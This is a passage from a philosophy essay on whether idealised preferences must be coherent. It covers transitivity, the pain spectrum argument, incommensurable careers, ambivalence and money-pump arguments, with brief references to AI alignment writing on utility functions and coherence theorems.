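| Judged larger | A | B | C |

Three cities can't each be larger than the next in a circle, so at least one of these judgements is false. Thorstad still expects the two-clue rule to be more accurate in general, because it makes people less likely to favour a city that happens to do unusually well on the top clue. He does not test this in detail.

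Each cycle so far has come from a single rule, but using several rules creates more chances for inconsistency. No quick rule works well in every situation, so people do better by switching between several. Suppose a shopper compares cereals feature by feature when she has time, and takes the familiar box when she is in a hurry. Each rule may suit its occasion, but nothing ensures that they agree. She could pick one cereal on Saturday and the other on Tuesday although neither the cereals nor her tastes have changed. If she used one rule for everything, she would avoid this inconsistency but often use the rule where it works badly. Thorstad concedes that this trade-off would be very hard to measure over a lifetime of decisions, so he offers a plausibility argument supported by cases.

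Other results favour coherence even for people who can't fully achieve it. Thorstad credits Staffel, partly in joint work with De Bona, with extending the traditional arguments for full coherence to support *approximate* coherence. One of those arguments concerns the accuracy of degrees of belief, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't, when the two should add up to 1. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Her inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether it rains or not. Lowering both degrees of belief to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.50 in either case. Lowering them only to 0.55 would reduce it to 0.505, so moving part of the way towards coherence also makes her more accurate whether or not it rains.

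This also helps explain how an unattainable ideal can guide people. In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Zynda (1996) argued that full coherence can matter to people who will never reach it, as long as some of them can meaningfully be said to come closer than others.

These results are compatible with Thorstad's because they answer a different question. The rain example compares two states of mind and shows that the more coherent one is more accurate, whereas Thorstad compares *methods* of reaching a state of mind. The flexible car buyer would do better if she reversed her preference for C over A and kept the others. But knowing this doesn't help her much in choosing between the flexible rule and the strict one, since neither gives her that ranking.

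It also matters how a person becomes coherent. If the woman in the rain example moved to 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, she would be coherent, but on a dry day her inaccuracy would rise to 1.62. Someone with a preference cycle often doesn't know which preference to change. Suppose that two of the flexible buyer's three preferences are right. Reversing the mistaken one would make all three right, but reversing either of the others would leave only one right. If she chose at random, she would have one and two-thirds right on average, fewer than the two she started with. So the cycle gives her a good reason to look for an error, but a poor reason to remove the cycle in whatever way she can.

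Thorstad's argument applies less clearly to idealised values. An idealised buyer presumably knows that a star is worth 600 dollars to her, so she could price every car accordingly, and her ranking would be both transitive and right. But nobody can consult her. Actual people have limited time and rough methods for working out what they would value, and a person who insists on coherence at every stage may settle early on the strict buyer's ranking and never discover how much she cares about safety.

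### What coherence would be a heuristic for

Each of these comparisons assumed a right answer, whether the size of a city, the weather, or what the buyer would pay for a star. A heuristic needs a similar standard, because it is good or bad only relative to some goal. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2019) judges heuristics by how well they suit a particular environment and serve goals such as accurate prediction or saving effort. He imagines a politician who wants the shortest tour of the 50 largest American cities. No computer could check all of the roughly 3 × 10⁶² routes in time, but she can start at home and always go to the nearest city she hasn't visited. This rule is good because it gives a fairly short tour, and she can measure a tour's length without referring to the rule. If coherence is a heuristic for idealising values, what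 corresponds to the length of the tour?

Some philosophers think that there are facts about what is good that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If those facts rank the options, then a cycle proves that at least one preference is mistaken, just as a cycle in someone's judgements about which cities are larger proves that at least one judgement is mistaken. The absence of a cycle proves much less. Someone who tossed a coin to settle each of the three comparisons between three options would avoid a cycle three times out of four. With ten options, coin tosses would give a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts, so a person who ranks ten options consistently is almost certainly following some principle, but that principle could be as irrelevant to what is good as alphabetical order.

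Work on the coherence of beliefs supports the same view. Moretti (2007), in *Ways in which coherence is confirmation conducive*, doubts that more coherent sets of statements are always more probable, other things being equal. Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, argues that coherence can still be a fallible indication of probability. Gigerenzer cites a study of 133 economists' beliefs about prostate cancer screening. The more coherent economists did not have more true beliefs than the others, and the most consistent one had the most false beliefs. The study covered only one group and one topic, so it can't show that coherence is useless as evidence, but it does suggest that coherence can be weak evidence.

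Even someone who believes in objective moral truth can distrust coherent moral theories, as Sayre-McCord (1985) does in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*. In his sense, a coherent theory has principles that never conflict, are all connected by justification, and answer every question the theory recognises as legitimate, which is a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. He accepts that it's reasonable to want this of an *ideal* theory, but denies that the theories people act on in the meantime should have to meet the same standard. He thinks our moral intuitions will most probably support conflicting principles, so anyone who demands coherence now must give up some intuitions, perhaps including sound ones. He even calls a theory's coherence overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. That seems too strong as a general rule, but a neat theory of a poorly understood subject may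 well be neat because it leaves things out.

Subjectivists have a harder time treating coherence as a heuristic, because they do not think there are independent facts about value for it to reveal. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raises this problem for idealisation in general. If a watch's reading made it the correct time, improving the watch would not help anyone discover the time, and the same is true of improving the conditions under which people value things. The subjectivist could reply that idealising gives more believable results, but she would then be choosing the conditions to fit verdicts she accepts on other grounds, and it would be hard to see why she needs the theory.

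Sobel replies that information lets a person respond to her options as they really are. This doesn't require independent facts about value. His pineapple example requires only facts about what pineapple tastes like, and those can play the role for preferences that truth plays for belief.

This reply supports some use of coherence, but only as a heuristic. A cycle in a person's preferences may be a sign that she has misunderstood one of the options, and she should take that sign seriously if she wants her desires to rest on accurate information. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his rejoinder to Sobel, Enoch observes that philosophers who base normative facts on our responses rarely let all our actual responses count, and instead privilege some over others. Sobel has a reason to privilege informed responses, but a subjectivist who also privileges coherent ones needs a further reason.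 Dorsey similarly argues that both sides have failed to notice how many roles idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory.

Subjectivists do have another candidate, which is what the person herself cares about on the whole. Suppose the car buyer would, given time, settle on 600 dollars a star. Her hasty preferences can be more or less faithful to this fact about her, even though it isn't a fact about the value of cars. Coherence would then be a heuristic for self-knowledge. This is probably the best answer available to a subjectivist, but it works only where the person has a settled view for her preferences to match. The students in Kim's example seemed to value holidays differently depending on whether they had to choose a job or name a salary. If neither answer is closer to what a student really wants, a clash between them doesn't show that she is mistaken about herself.

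### When to set coherence aside

A heuristic should count for less as the mistakes it might reveal become less likely. To take invented figures, suppose that 80 per cent of the cycles people notice in their own preferences come from some oversight, and that a careful review finds an oversight, if there is one, nine times out of ten. If someone notices a cycle, reviews her preferences carefully and finds nothing, the probability that she has overlooked something falls from 80 per cent to about 29 per cent. A second, independent review that also finds nothing lowers it to about 4 per cent. By then she has little reason to distrust her preferences merely because they are circular.

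An idealised person has all the relevant information and has reviewed her values with great care, so the warning from incoherence is weakest in her case, which is the one that matters for the theory. Someone who takes coherence to be only a heuristic can rely on it heavily while working out what a person would value, and still accept a final result that contains a cycle.

People who are certain that all options can be ranked by how good they are can't reason in this way. They believe every cycle contains a mistake, so if a search finds none, they must conclude that the search missed it. They may still have good reason to leave the cycle alone for now, because changing a preference without knowing which one is mistaken could easily replace a sound preference with a bad one. But they can't regard the person's values as fully corrected until someone finds the mistake.

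What the person would have to give up also matters. A mother might be sure that she shouldn't break a promise to her daughter for a week's extra pay, then discover that this preference belongs to a cycle. She may be much surer of it than of the claim that all her preferences must fit into a ranking. If she has reconsidered the other preferences in the cycle and they seem right too, it would be perverse to abandon this one just to make the set consistent.

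The case for overriding coherence is weaker if the cycle does harm. A buyer with cyclic preferences who kept swapping cars could lose money on every swap. According to Gigerenzer, though, a review he wrote with Arkes and Hertwig found little evidence that this happens to people. If it did happen to her, she would have good reason to stop swapping, but she could stop and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

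## The view that some sound values are incoherent

If coherence is only a heuristic, an idealised person may still have a preference cycle. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain values are incoherent *because* they respond properly to what matters. If they are right, an idealiser who insists on coherence will sometimes make good values worse. The boldest argument of this kind is against transitivity.

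### From agony to a hangnail

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin devised "spectrum arguments", which reach a cycle by small steps. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) describes 26 imaginary lives of equal length that differ only in the pain they contain.

| Life | Length of the pain | Intensity of the pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Excruciating agony |
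| B | 2 years | Slightly less than in A |
| C | 4 years | Slightly less than in B |
| D to X | Twice as long at each step | Slightly less at each step |
| Y | About 16.8 million years | Mild |
| Z | About 33.6 million years | Slightly less than in Y, like a hangnail |

A seems better than B to many people, because a slight drop in intensity doesn't make up for a second year of near-agony. For the same reason, B seems better than C, C better than D, and so on down to Z. By transitivity, A must then be better than Z. But Z contains nothing worse than a hangnail, and many people think a hangnail of any duration is better than a year of agony, so their judgements form a cycle.

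People seem to use two standards to compare pains. When two pains are close in intensity, they roughly multiply intensity by length. When one pain would ruin part of a life and the other would hardly affect it, they stop multiplying. Suppose, for illustration, that each pain is 17 per cent less intense than the one before. After 25 steps, the intensity is about 1 per cent of what it was, but the pain lasts over 33 million times as long. Multiplying would then make Z about 300,000 times worse than A, which few people accept.

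Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, estimates from informal polls of audiences that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked give each of these answers. In his version, the final choice is between two years of torture and one extra mosquito bite a month for a very long life. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, discusses similar cases in which a grave harm to one person is weighed against small harms to many, and cites a study in which only a minority of respondents held both of the views that produce the cycle.

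Temkin suggests that goodness may be "essentially comparative", meaning that how much a factor counts can depend on which options one is comparing. The length of the pain would then matter a lot between A and B but very little between A and Z, and we would have no reason to expect transitivity. If each life instead had a fixed degree of goodness that depended only on what was in it, transitivity would follow, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now claims only that people can't keep both standards and transitivity, and that each of the three is very hard to give up.

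If the cycle is real, a person who judged every pair of lives correctly would have cyclic preferences. An idealiser who required transitivity would have to make her wrong about at least one pair.

### Where the cycle might go wrong

The philosopher John Broome thinks transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal, and Broome holds that "better than" works the same way. Temkin grants that people may use the words that way. But he is interested in what there is most reason to rank higher from an impartial perspective, and he thinks the nature of goodness determines whether such rankings are transitive. He seems right that the meaning of a word can't settle whether they are. Even if Broome is right about "better", a person's preferences are attitudes, and they could still form a cycle.

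A more technical objection is that the series may never get from agony to a hangnail. Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, compare the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If the cuts in intensity have to keep shrinking, they may never add up to enough. For example, if the pain starts at an intensity of 100, cuts of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never bring it below 80. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, answers that the cuts can all be the same size, which seems just as plausible and guarantees that the series ends. He adds that people probably can't distinguish infinitely many levels of pain.

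In a later paper, *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore compare this kind of reasoning to the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet someone who keeps removing grains will end up with no heap. The paper concerns a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Alice wears a machine that gives her a continuous electric current, which she controls with a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she is offered $10,000 to turn the dial up one notch, but she can never turn it back. Neighbouring notches feel the same to her, so she always seems to have good reason to turn the dial up. At 1,000, however, she is in such pain that she would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

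Voorhoeve and Binmore first point out that neighbouring notches can't *all* feel the same to Alice. If she felt nothing at 0 and each notch felt just like the last, she would feel nothing at 1,000. Some notches must at least raise her chance of discomfort. Alice might reply that each increase is tiny and 10,000 dollars is not. In that case she is reasoning much like the job chooser, who ignored small differences in pay and chose by interest. Alice ignores the added pain at each step, but it decides her choice when she compares the two ends of the dial.

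As a remedy, they suggest that Alice price each distant notch relative to notch 0. Suppose she would need to receive 60,000 dollars at notch 0 to be as well off as at notch 11, but would pay up to 50,000 dollars to stay at 0 and avoid notch 749. Then notch 11 is better than notch 749. Prices can't form a cycle, so preferences based on them can't either. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of 'better than'* applies the same diagnosis to Rachels and Temkin's example and concludes that people should be suspicious of their cyclic preferences.

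This is a good reason for Alice to think again, but it doesn't prove that she has made a mistake. Her prices would form an order whatever she felt about the notches, so the order alone can't show that she was wrong before. Voorhoeve and Binmore sensibly tell her to check her prices against direct comparisons and to repeat the exercise from other starting points. They expect her to reach a transitive ranking eventually, which Rachels and Temkin doubt. Someone who compares A with B in the pain spectrum may also notice the drop in intensity and judge it too small to make up for another year of near-agony.

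Nebel argues against the cycle without assuming transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life in the series, and supposes that this is just enough to make A neutral, neither good nor bad overall. (Readers who think it would take more ecstasy can add more.) Some later life is surely still bad, such as D, which has eight years of severe pain and the same three years of ecstasy. Nebel then relies on what he calls the badness principle, which is that anything worse than something bad is also bad. E is worse than D, so E is bad. F is worse than E, so F is bad, and so on to Z. But A is supposed to be worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the supposition that A is neutral.

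Temkin might reject the badness principle. He has argued that something similar fails for hair, because a head could become hairier at every step by gaining hair that was less evenly spread, until it had a large bald spot and was no longer hairy. Nebel finds it hard to believe that the amount of hair could matter to which head is hairier but not to whether a head is hairy. He adds that someone with the corresponding attitudes would want one outcome, prefer a second outcome to it, and yet not want the second, which he thinks is probably impossible, not just irrational.

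Nebel admits that none of this is decisive. He tentatively suggests that the false judgement in the spectrum is about one of the small steps, as in the paradox of the heap, but it could also be the comparison between A and Z. Voorhoeve mentions evidence that people undervalue harms to very large numbers of people, and they may be no better at valuing 33.6 million years, which nobody can imagine.

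Even if Nebel is right, many smaller cycles are consistent with his argument. The badness principle requires only that either all or none of the options in a cycle be bad, and a job chooser who thinks A, B and C are all good jobs meets that requirement.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

Completeness is easier to attack. The usual argument against it, from philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, uses a small improvement to one of two options. Suppose a woman can become a midwife or a translator, each paying 50,000 dollars a year. She knows a lot about both careers and prefers neither. She isn't indifferent between them, because if midwifery paid 500 dollars more, she still wouldn't prefer it to translating, although she would prefer it to midwifery at the old salary.

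Let M be midwifery, M+ midwifery with the pay rise, and T translating. The argument is then:

1. She prefers M+ to M.
2. If she were indifferent between M and T, she would prefer M+ to T.
3. She does not prefer M+ to T.
4. So she is not indifferent between M and T.

She doesn't prefer M to T or T to M either, so her preferences are incomplete. The incompleteness is limited, since an extra 30,000 dollars might well give her a preference. If her preferences reflect how good the careers are for her, neither career is better than the other and they are not equally good, which makes them incommensurable. Chang holds that such options can still be comparable and calls them "on a par".

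The best reply is that one career may really be better for her by more than 500 dollars' worth, and she can't tell which. That is plausible for most people choosing a career, since nobody knows what 30 years of midwifery will be like. But an idealised person has the relevant information, so the reply must be that there is a ranking even she can't detect. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can say this, but a subjectivist would find it much harder.

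If "prefers" is instead vague, it is unsettled whether she prefers M+ to T. Her preferences then have no definite gap, but they don't include a definite ranking either, so an idealiser who wrote one down would be making it up.

The second premise is also open to question, because it depends on the principle that if two options are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other. Temkin notes that this principle follows if each option has a fixed degree of goodness. The principle may fail if goodness is essentially comparative, so anyone who accepts the spectrum cycle because they hold that view of goodness needs other support for the small-improvement argument.

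*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of AI researchers who represent a person's values by a single utility function. Such a function has to rank one of M and T above the other or score them exactly equal, even if the person neither prefers one nor considers them equal. One alternative the paper lists is to give each option several scores. M+ would then score higher than M on pay and the same on everything else, but M+ and T could each score higher than the other on something.

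### The polite guest

Coherence can also fail when the same options appear on different menus. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered slices of 80 and 100 grams, she takes the 80-gram slice. If there is also a 120-gram slice, she takes the 100-gram one. She would take the smaller of any two slices, so her choices between pairs form no cycle. They suggest that she prefers the 80-gram slice to the other two, but she doesn't take it when offered all three.

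This breaks a common condition on consistent choice. If someone picks an option from a menu, she should still pick it when a different option is removed. The guest picks the 100-gram slice from three but no longer picks it once the 120-gram slice is removed. Yet she knows exactly what she wants, and it would be absurd to tell her to reflect until she stopped being polite.

A defender of coherence can reply that the description of her options leaves out what she cares about. Taking a 100-gram slice when it is the largest is a different option from taking it when there is a larger one. Her choices fit a single ranking if she ranks taking the 100-gram slice when there is a larger one first, taking the 80-gram slice second, and taking the 100-gram slice when it is the largest third.

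Voorhoeve uses the same method on a moral version of the spectrum argument. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Many philosophers would help the 10,000 rather than the one, the billions rather than the 10,000, and the one rather than the billions. Voorhoeve sets out a principle that could explain these choices: a person's claim to help is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The billions' claims are then relevant against those of the 10,000, but not against that of the person who is dying.

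On this view, helping the billions when their claims are relevant is a different option from helping them when their claims are irrelevant. Helping them when their claims are relevant is better than helping the 10,000, which is better than helping the one, which is better than helping the billions when their claims are irrelevant, so the cycle disappears. Temkin objects that transitivity then becomes much less useful, because we can no longer compare options two at a time and discard the worse one. Voorhoeve replies that transitivity matters mainly because it keeps people from having to reject every option in favour of another, and that it still does this when we describe the options properly.

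The reply works well in these cases, but it is hard to limit it to them. The job chooser could also say that she was never choosing among three jobs, because taking A instead of B differs from taking A instead of C. She would then have six options, each appearing in only one of her comparisons, so her preferences would contain no cycle.

Anyone could do this, whatever they chose. If the description of an option may include the whole menu, no option appears on two menus. We can then assign 1 to whatever a person picks from each menu and 0 to everything else on it. She will always pick the option with the highest number, even if she chooses by tossing a coin. Everyone would therefore count as coherent, so requiring coherence would exclude nothing.

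So there must be a limit on which differences count. Following Broome, Voorhoeve describes options only by features that the view treats as grounds for choice. The guest can then mention greed. But the job chooser could say that the *size* of a pay gap is one of her grounds, so the limit may not exclude her cycle either.

A better test is to ask her to compare options across menus. Suppose she takes job C. Does it matter to her, over the years she works there, whether she turned down A or B to get it? If it doesn't, and she would say the same about A and B, then her preferences are still cyclic, because she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A whichever job she turned down to get each one. The guest would answer differently, because she would rather have a 100-gram slice when a larger one was left on the plate.

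This test gives coherence some content, but its result depends on the job chooser's answer. If she insists that it matters to her which job she turned down, she passes. An idealiser could reply that it shouldn't matter, and may well be right, but that is a judgement about what is worth caring about, not about how her preferences fit together. The idealiser can either keep the condition purely formal and let her pass, or exclude her by making a judgement about value.

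### Wanting and not wanting a child

Conflicting desires can also be an appropriate response to a choice. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, discuss a person who is thinking about having a child. Suppose she is curious what the child would be like and wants to care for someone from the beginning of their life, but she also wants to sleep through the night and worries that the child might be unhappy. So she wants to have a child, wants not to have one, and can't judge that either would be better. Feldman and Hazlett call this ambivalence. A recovering addict who craves a drug isn't ambivalent in their sense if the addict judges it best to abstain.

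Proponents of this view argue that it is fitting to desire something if it is good, and that having a child can be good in some ways while not having one is good in others. It is then fitting both to want a child and to want not to have one, and a person who had only one of these desires would be missing something. Beliefs are different, because a claim and its negation can't both be true.

They also think it can be reasonable to leave such a conflict unresolved. The options may seem equally good, or incommensurable, or too complicated for anyone to judge. The choice may also change the person's values so much that she has no stable standard to judge it by.

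Idealisation would help with some of this. Better information would make the choice less complicated, and someone who finds two options equally good can be indifferent between them, which doesn't violate completeness. But information won't make incommensurable options commensurable. Even if the woman knew exactly how motherhood would change her, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by the values she has now or the ones she would have later.

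The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the opposite ideal, wholeheartedness, in which a person is clear about which side of a conflict she is on. He accepted that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable but denied that it is ever desirable for its own sake. Feldman and Hazlett reply that if the woman takes a side, the rejected desire may stay with her and feel alien. If she does get rid of it, she may betray something she values, such as her independence or her wish to continue the family line. This matters for idealising values, because an easy way to make someone's values more harmonious is to delete half of what she cares about.

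But a defender of coherence can accept nearly all of this. The woman, like the tired guest who wanted both to leave the party and to stay, wants each option for what is good about it, and her overall preferences don't conflict. Feldman and Hazlett themselves say that the same thing can't be both best and not best.

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that some apparent conflicts of this kind are not real. He imagined wanting wine with dinner but having exercises to mark afterwards. He could consistently rank marking the exercises above drinking the wine, and drinking the wine above an evening with neither. Feldman and Hazlett answer that this describes someone who has made up his mind. The woman hasn't, so she lacks a complete ranking. Her case does count against stricter ideals, such as Smith's unified set of desires, and against anyone who expects idealised values to contain no conflict.

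### Cycles and gaps

The women choosing careers and thinking about children lack a preference, and a missing preference doesn't conflict with anything. So someone can give up completeness and still insist that idealised preferences contain no cycles. This leaves open whether others could exploit people with such gaps, and how to act on a partial ranking.

Giving up completeness may even help defend transitivity. Some philosophers answer the spectrum argument by saying that certain neighbouring lives are incommensurable, which would break the chain from A to Z. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield also argues that Temkin's comparative view of goodness gives very limited support to intransitivity.

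Nebel doubts incommensurability helps. He thinks something bad is always worse than anything comparable that isn't bad. If so, when a series starts with a bad life and no life is better than the one before, every life in it is bad, even if some neighbouring lives are incommensurable. One of his series starts with a life that seems bad and ends with one that seems good, so it would still lead to a contradiction.

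The two careers cast some doubt on this principle. Suppose a career counts as bad if it is worse than translating for $50,000. Then translating for $49,500 is bad, and midwifery for $50,000 is not. But if the careers are incommensurable, midwifery for $50,000 needn't be better than translating for $49,500. So incommensurability remains a possible answer to the spectrum argument.

The spectrum argument and the polite guest challenge coherence itself, because they involve definite preferences and choices. The guest's choices are coherent once we describe her options in a way she would accept. That leaves the spectrum argument as the main reason to think that sound preferences could be cyclic, and it succeeds only if all 25 small steps and the final comparison between A and Z are correct.

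## Does incoherence leave a person worse off?

Even if a preference cycle is not a fault in itself, it might cost a person money. If cycles reliably did so, even someone who thinks coherence is only a heuristic would have a practical reason to remove them from people's values. The money pump is the usual argument that cycles reliably cost people money.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose the job chooser has accepted job C, and a recruiter who controls all three jobs lets her switch for a fee. She prefers B to C, so she pays 10 dollars for B. Then she pays 10 dollars for A, and another 10 for C. She is back in the job she began with and has 30 dollars less, and the recruiter can offer her the same trades again.

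The first money pump, from 1955, was also about jobs. In Gustafsson's retelling (*Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022), a dean sells a new professor one contract after another for 20 dollars each, until the professor is back with the original contract and 60 dollars poorer. The recruiter could charge the job chooser much more, nearly 1,000 dollars a round, if she counts each fee against her first year's pay. She will then pay anything under 100 dollars to move from C to B, because the pay gap stays below 1,000 dollars. For the same reason, she will pay anything under 300 dollars to move from B to A and anything under 600 to move from A to C.

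The argument needs more than a cycle in her preferences. She must be willing to pay something for a job she prefers, and she must mind having less money. Her rule doesn't cover two equally interesting jobs, so we must add that she would then take the better-paid one. Otherwise she loses nothing she cares about by ending up with C and 30 dollars less. Her preferences must stay the same, and at each step she must compare only the jobs still open to her. C must also be the same option at the end as at the beginning. She could deny this if she cared which job she had turned down to get it.

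She must also fail to look ahead. If she doesn't know what offers are coming, her loss may only show that the recruiter knew more than she did. But if she knows about all three, she can see that if she trades B for A, she will then trade A for C, having paid 30 dollars in all. She would rather keep B, so she pays 10 dollars for it and stops, with a job she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson therefore relies on a different pump, developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, that works on people who look ahead. This time she starts with job A.

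| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She pays 10 dollars, keeps A and gets no more offers | She gets the second offer |
| Second | She moves to B for nothing | She gets the third offer |
| Third | She moves to C for nothing | She keeps A for nothing |

She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between A with 10 dollars less and B, and she prefers A even at that price. She pays 10 dollars for a job she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small changes in a person's wealth don't affect her preferences, Gustafsson can extend the series until she pays over a million dollars.

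She might protest that paying was sensible, since she knew she would give in to the third offer. Gustafsson agrees that it was sensible given her preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they are the reason she can't count on herself to refuse.

The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to treat people as having no memory, when they could consider the whole series of offers as they choose. The job chooser could resolve at the start to refuse all three offers, and remember her resolution. But at the third offer she would have to turn down C, although she prefers it to A. She would avoid the money pump only by acting against one of the preferences in her cycle, so the resolution does little to defend that preference as a guide to what she should do.

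### Gaps are safer than cycles

People with incomplete preferences seem open to a similar money pump, which Gustafsson credits to Ruth Chang. Someone swaps A for B, an option she can't rank against A, and then swaps B for a slightly worse version of A.

The woman choosing between midwifery and translating has no preference between them, whether or not midwifery pays 500 dollars a year more. Suppose she has the better-paid midwifery job. She may swap it for translating, and then swap translating for midwifery without the extra pay. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they lose her 500 dollars a year.

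She could have refused either swap without acting against her preferences, though, whereas the job chooser's preferences required a particular choice at every step. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and doesn't think it works as a way to exploit people, because the recruiter might only give her one job in exchange for the other.

He therefore builds a money pump that does force her. Suppose a difference of a few hundred dollars never settles her choice between the two careers, and she starts as a midwife earning $50,000.

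| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Midwifery at 49,900 dollars | She gets the second offer |
| Second | Midwifery at 49,800 dollars | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Translating at 50,000 dollars | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Translating at 49,900 dollars | Midwifery at 50,000 dollars |

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. If she refuses the third, she could therefore end up translating for 49,900 dollars instead of 50,000, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to translating for 50,000. Gustafsson thinks a rational person won't take such a risk with nothing to gain, so she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between midwifery at 49,800 dollars and translating at 50,000, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she could therefore end up with midwifery at 49,800 dollars instead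 of 49,900, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to midwifery at 49,900. So she accepts the first offer and takes a pay cut of 100 dollars, although she would have kept her full salary by refusing all four offers.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, answers that she should adopt a policy of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. In Chang's pump, once she has given up midwifery with the extra 500 dollars, she won't accept it without them. The policy also defeats Gustafsson's pump. Having refused midwifery at 49,900 dollars, she won't take it at 49,800, and having refused translating at 50,000 dollars, she won't take it at 49,900. So if she refuses the first offer, she ends up in one career or the other on 50,000 dollars, and she has no reason to accept a pay cut.

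Thornley argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if she prefers A to B, so that the policy rules B out, and prefers B to C. By transitivity, she would then also prefer A to C. She would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept A.

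This proof also shows why the policy can't solve the job chooser's problem. She might turn down A for a choice between B and C because she prefers C to A. When she faces that choice, she prefers B to C, but B is worse than A, which she turned down, so the policy makes her take C against her preference.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the idea into a formal rule. Under this rule, a person should pick, from the plans acceptable to her now, one that was never worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that people who follow the rule avoid sure losses, even when they are uncertain what will happen. The proofs don't require transitivity, only that no cycle contains a strict preference, so they cover someone who prefers A to B and B to C and has no view about A and C. She can avoid being exploited by looking ahead. If she picked C over A, she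 would then pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. Seeing that this would leave her with A and two pennies less, she will pick A at the start.

John Wentworth once thought that nobody could exploit a person who would rather keep whichever pizza he already had, anchovy or mushroom. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell withdraw this and hold that incomplete preferences do lead people to choose a strategy that is worse by their own standards. Petersen replies with proofs that this is false of people who follow the rule, though it may be true of people who don't.

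### Remembering what one refused

Thornley's policy does have a drawback, because it can permit different choices to people with the same preferences and options. Suppose two women with the same preferences are each choosing between midwifery and translating at 50,000 dollars. An hour ago, one of them turned down midwifery at 50,500 dollars. The policy forbids her to become a midwife now but allows the other woman to. Gustafsson objects that the better-paid job is no longer available, so having turned it down is a sunk cost. On his view, only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her.

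But people who act on sunk costs usually go wrong by doing something they would otherwise rather not do, such as sitting through a dull play because the ticket was expensive. This woman has no preference between the two jobs and might otherwise have tossed a coin, so letting her past refusal settle the choice seems to do her little harm.

In a post about artificial agents, Thornley argues against the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. He points out that the theorems people cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't imply this. One of them, the complete class theorem, does mention such strategies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

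Some readers objected that coherence theorems plainly exist and that Thornley had merely defined the term to exclude them. He replied that they could use the term more broadly, but the claim about worse strategies would still be false. One of these readers also found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic case in which a powerful and useful AI system would lack it. The example of the two careers seems realistic, at least for people.

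A more interesting objection is that if a person remembers what she has refused and never goes back on it, her choices may gradually come to look as if she ranked everything. Thornley said that he was still working out his view of this. Petersen argues that it won't happen in general. If no new options turn up, the rule against going back on refusals never fills in her preferences, and if some do, it can fill them in only up to a fixed limit. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the rule merely moves the filling-in of preferences to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan.

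Unpredictability may matter to someone trying to build a machine that behaves in a particular way. An idealiser can ignore it, because she wants to know what the person values. If the person picked translating arbitrarily and then stuck to it, their choices would become predictable without revealing a preference for translating.

### Bad by whose standards?

So the pump threatens people with cyclic preferences far more than people with gaps in their preferences. It is still unclear why the job chooser should regard her 30 dollars as wasted. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that waste gives an incoherent agent a reason to change. She imagines a program that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades it to 7 dollars to add morning classes, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to evenings only. The user now pays 6 dollars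 for less than she had for 5. If the program prefers her to have more money, that preference counts against the way it makes decisions. In a note, however, Grace doubts that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, necessarily want to reform.

The job chooser's case shows why. She swaps C for B, B for A, and A for C, losing 10 dollars each time, and she prefers each result to what she had before. She is worse off only if we compare the end, C with 30 dollars less, with the beginning. That comparison is one more preference in the cycle, and it is unclear why it should overrule the other three.

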